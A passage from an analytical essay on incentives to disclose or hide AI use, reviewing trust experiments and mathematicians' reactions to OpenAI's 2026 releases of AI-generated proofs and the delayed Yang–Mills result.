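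The process stops early if publishing is expensive. Suppose a company will publish only if doing so raises customers' estimate of it by more than 25 points. The company at 90% publishes, and then the one at 70% does. The company at 50% would gain only 20 points, so it and the two below it stay silent. Customers should now expect 30% from a silent company, which is 20 points too low for the company at 50%.

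The assumption that disclosure is free fails for AI work, and so do three others in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. First, customers must be able to verify a company's claims, but a reader usually can't tell whether a company deleted failed runs before publishing its log. Second, customers must know that the company has the information. OpenAI's staff didn't keep clear transcripts during First Proof's first round, and outsiders can't tell whether a team has nothing to publish or is hiding something. Third, customers must notice that something is missing, but studies of real markets and laboratory experiments have both found people too trusting about what sellers leave out.

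The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what good news is. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that saying nothing can be safest for someone unsure what the audience wants. A young mathematician who reports that an AI found the main lemma might impress a technology company but put off a university hiring committee. If both will read the paper, leaving out the AI's role is tempting even when there is nothing shameful to report.

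Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A famous laboratory may likewise expect people to believe it without a transcript, so its failure to publish one could be a weaker warning than a start-up's.

### The price of admitting to AI use

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people who disclose using AI lose some of other people's trust, a drawback that the simplest argument for honesty about AI leaves out. The evidence comes from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to their *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025).

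The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes research on AI disclosure in situations ranging from grading to job applications. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

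Trust fell across different wordings of the disclosure, even when people already knew about the AI, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann also found that people were trusted less when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

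Schilke and Reimann's later *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They first analysed what people wrote when asked about AI use, then ran an experiment in which participants read a short scenario. Disclosing AI use made the work seem less typical of how such a job is done. This made the person seem less committed and less authentic, and so less trustworthy. A replication showed the same pattern, which strengthens the original finding, though a replication by an independent team would strengthen it more.

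In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line note or a detailed statement. Only the detailed statement lowered readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe to the fictional outlet. This seems to contradict the finding that any admission lowers trust, but with 40 participants the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line note.

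### Whether more detail helps

The detailed statements in this experiment were longer than the one-line notes, but they also disclosed more use of AI. For lightly edited articles, the one-line note mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed version listed help with structuring content, refining language and suggesting fact-checks. Readers may have trusted the article less because they learned that AI had done more of the work, rather than because the statement was more detailed.

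The detailed statements also gave readers very little to check. They said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Ruiz and Haas's full statement lists who checked each part, how many failures there were and where to find the repository. Prajod and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested something closer to Ruiz and Haas's approach. Labelling news articles as AI-generated made readers trust them less, but the loss was smaller when the articles' sources were listed. Giving readers evidence may therefore preserve trust better than giving them a longer description.

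About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed statements. Most of the others wanted a single line with more detail available on request, which is roughly what a short statement with a link to a repository provides.

Some loss of trust may be useful. *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* (Fairless, 2026), a forum post, argues that disclosure helps readers decide how sceptical to be. A commenter, River, compared this to making writers declare whether they used Microsoft Word, since the author is responsible for the claims either way. Fairless replied that someone reading 80 pages of calculations would want to know if the author's calculator made random errors. This is a good answer, because authors who take responsibility for a text don't always check it. In the news experiment, readers looked up an article's sources more often after either kind of disclosure,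 and most often after the detailed one. The researchers treated this as a sign of lower trust, but an editor might welcome the extra checking.

### Who gains by hiding what

A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to hide AI use can be. Suppose an author would lose 16% of readers' trust by disclosing it and twice as much if exposed. Hiding it then loses less trust, on average, whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. For a proof or an essay, the chance is probably far lower.

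*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites two figures that suggest how common hiding AI use may be. In a survey of 816 researchers, 81% had used AI in their research, but in a separate set of more than 2,000 articles on medical education, only 2.5% disclosed any use. If both figures applied to the same papers, AI users would have written 81% of all the papers and about 80.5% of those without a statement, so a reader would learn almost nothing from a missing statement.

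The two groups are different, and many of the uses were probably too small to need reporting, so the real gap is smaller. Confusion or forgetting may also explain some of it. In an experiment by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, people who had worked with an AI often misremembered a week later which ideas had been their own.

One proposed remedy is DAISY, a form that asks authors how they used AI and drafts a statement from their answers. In a study with 31 academic authors, statements written with DAISY were more complete and on average 127 characters longer. The authors felt no less comfortable with these statements, even though they disclosed more. This is encouraging, but the study did not measure whether readers trusted the authors.

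Compulsory disclosure probably wouldn't remove the loss of trust, given what Schilke and Reimann found. It would spread the loss across everyone who uses AI, so honest authors would be at less of a disadvantage. People may also react differently once nearly every paper includes a disclosure statement. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

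A mathematician may want to hide how much of the work the AI did, but AI companies have the opposite incentive. When OpenAI announces that its model proved a theorem, everyone already knows that AI was involved, and a transcript could embarrass the company by showing that people helped. A company therefore can't use these experiments to justify withholding its prompts.

### What mathematicians objected to in October

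OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October 2026 brought strong reactions from mathematicians, but only some of their complaints were about missing records.

Henry Wilton's objection is at least partly about missing information. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on a mathematicians' blog, he complains that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its model failed. He thinks no serious scientific discussion of the tools is possible without this information. OpenAI had, however, given a rough number of attempts, from which readers could estimate the failure rate. Leech and colleagues object to a record that OpenAI did publish, ten summaries of the model's work, because OpenAI called them "reasoning traces".

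This complaint is older than the October release. In February, Howlett (2026) reported in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* that the test's founders designed it because they were frustrated with companies that claimed mathematical results without being transparent.

#### Proofs that nobody can read

Other mathematicians were unhappy with the finished proofs. After the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "the paper is not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Tristan Buckmaster, who had his own dispute with OpenAI, called the paper terribly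 written, though he admitted that his own rushed paper was not very well written either.

Few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, and a full transcript would not make the paper easier to read. The paper needs rewriting, so AGMAI asks companies to produce a version of each proof with a friendly introduction and precise statements. This is separate from its request for prompts and costs.

Complaints about credit can sometimes be checked without a transcript. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute ideas correctly in their August paper on non-sofic groups, but he blamed the company's "big PR machine" for an announcement that seemed to ignore two recent papers by other people. Anyone could confirm this by reading the papers.

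#### A call to stop working with OpenAI

The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to end their work with OpenAI. Its statement, which also appeared on Tao's blog, describes the release of over 700 files at once as "a demonstration of power" and rejects the claim that it advances mathematics (AHM, 2026). The main objections are that mathematicians never asked for this work and that AGMAI had asked companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. The statement doesn't mention prompts, transcripts or failure rates.

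AHM is right about AGMAI's first request, which OpenAI ignored. But in the same recommendations, AGMAI asks any company that already has significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible. Even a perfect record for all 372 results would probably not have satisfied AHM, so its statement is poor evidence that missing records destroy trust and better evidence that some mathematicians reject the whole enterprise.

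Hairer, a member of AGMAI, had already explained why he preferred to talk to the companies. They had been releasing important results with very poor scholarship, and he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterwards. AI had also raised questions about credit and understanding that mathematicians could not settle by ignoring the companies. Refusing to talk would have let OpenAI portray them as Luddites. He had also signed a statement, since endorsed by nearly 8,000 mathematicians, that called on AI companies to help address these problems, and he felt it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to discuss them.

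Hairer expected the companies to use the group for publicity, and two weeks later AHM accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from it. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, doubted that advice would help, because the companies could have hired mathematicians if they cared about academic standards. The early results slightly support Hairer's position, since OpenAI began to disclose how many problems it had tried only after AGMAI's recommendations. The request may not have caused the change, but a boycott would have given OpenAI less reason to listen.

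#### Those who welcomed the results

Many mathematicians were impressed by the results themselves. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told The New York Times (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026) that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked." In the Proofs and Prompts collection, Roman Sauer writes that he was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. He recognised the technique from the proofs alone because he knew the literature so well.

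In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford compares mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems to cancer researchers who would turn down a quick cure because they value running experiments. He thinks mathematics should increase public knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discovery. He doesn't excuse OpenAI's alleged failures over credit and confidentiality, but he says mathematicians scoop one another more often than they admit.

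Readers can be enthusiastic about the results and still want the records. If the aim is public knowledge, as Juhász argues, the public could also learn from the prompts and failed attempts.

### A month without the proof

Sometimes outsiders have neither a record nor finished work. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts ("shepherds") to advise on each release.

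The physics result was about Yang–Mills theory, the basis of physicists' account of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI withheld it from the public and let a group of experts decide when to release it. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese report on interviews by The Verge, describes researchers who took the three results seriously but were irritated by the release arrangements. Many wanted the whole field to help check the results and asked why OpenAI was choosing experts to control the process.

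AGMAI asked for the immediate release of a result, almost certainly the Yang–Mills proof, though it doesn't name the result in the passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon on 27 October. The group expressed respect for the scientists involved but held that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for a Lean formalization, which by OpenAI's own account was now complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

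The experts released everything they had on 25 November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend the wait by describing what they found. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

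These are good reasons for a check before anyone celebrates, but weaker reasons for secrecy, because other physicists might have found the same faults sooner if they'd had the files. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, but concede that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. Until physicists agree on a policy, the group will publish material without delay, mark each item as unassessed, and list the problems it already knows about. This seems better than either original position, because everyone gets the files at once and nobody has reason to mistake publication for approval.

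The delay probably reduced trust less than an unexplained one would have, because outsiders knew who had the proof and why they were holding it. An honest group is more likely to stay silent when it has a public reason to, so readers should infer less from the silence. But the reason has to explain what is missing, and OpenAI's original reason no longer did once the formalization was finished.

### What the public notices

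Most people hear about an AI result from a headline, which rarely mentions whether the company published its prompts. They can't be suspicious of a missing record if they don't know the company could have published one. Experts who notice can point it out, as programmers did with Cursor's browser, but by then many people will have read only the original claim.

Reputation may matter more to the public than records. Prajod and colleagues cite research in which news audiences said they wanted transparency about AI, but also trusted established news organisations to use it responsibly without giving technical details. If people judge AI companies in the same way, a well-liked company could withhold its transcripts without losing much trust, and a distrusted one might gain little by publishing them.

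None of this is direct evidence about missing records. The experiments measured trust in a professor, a designer or a news outlet that had used AI, not belief in a company's claim that its AI worked alone. People who distrust AI-written news might still easily believe such a claim.

Researchers could test this by showing the same announcement to three groups. The first would see only the announcement. The second would also be told that the company had refused to publish its prompts and transcripts, and the third that outsiders had read the prompts and transcripts and confirmed the claim. Everyone would estimate how much people had helped the AI. If the first group's estimates matched the third's, the public would be treating an unsupported claim as though somebody had checked it.
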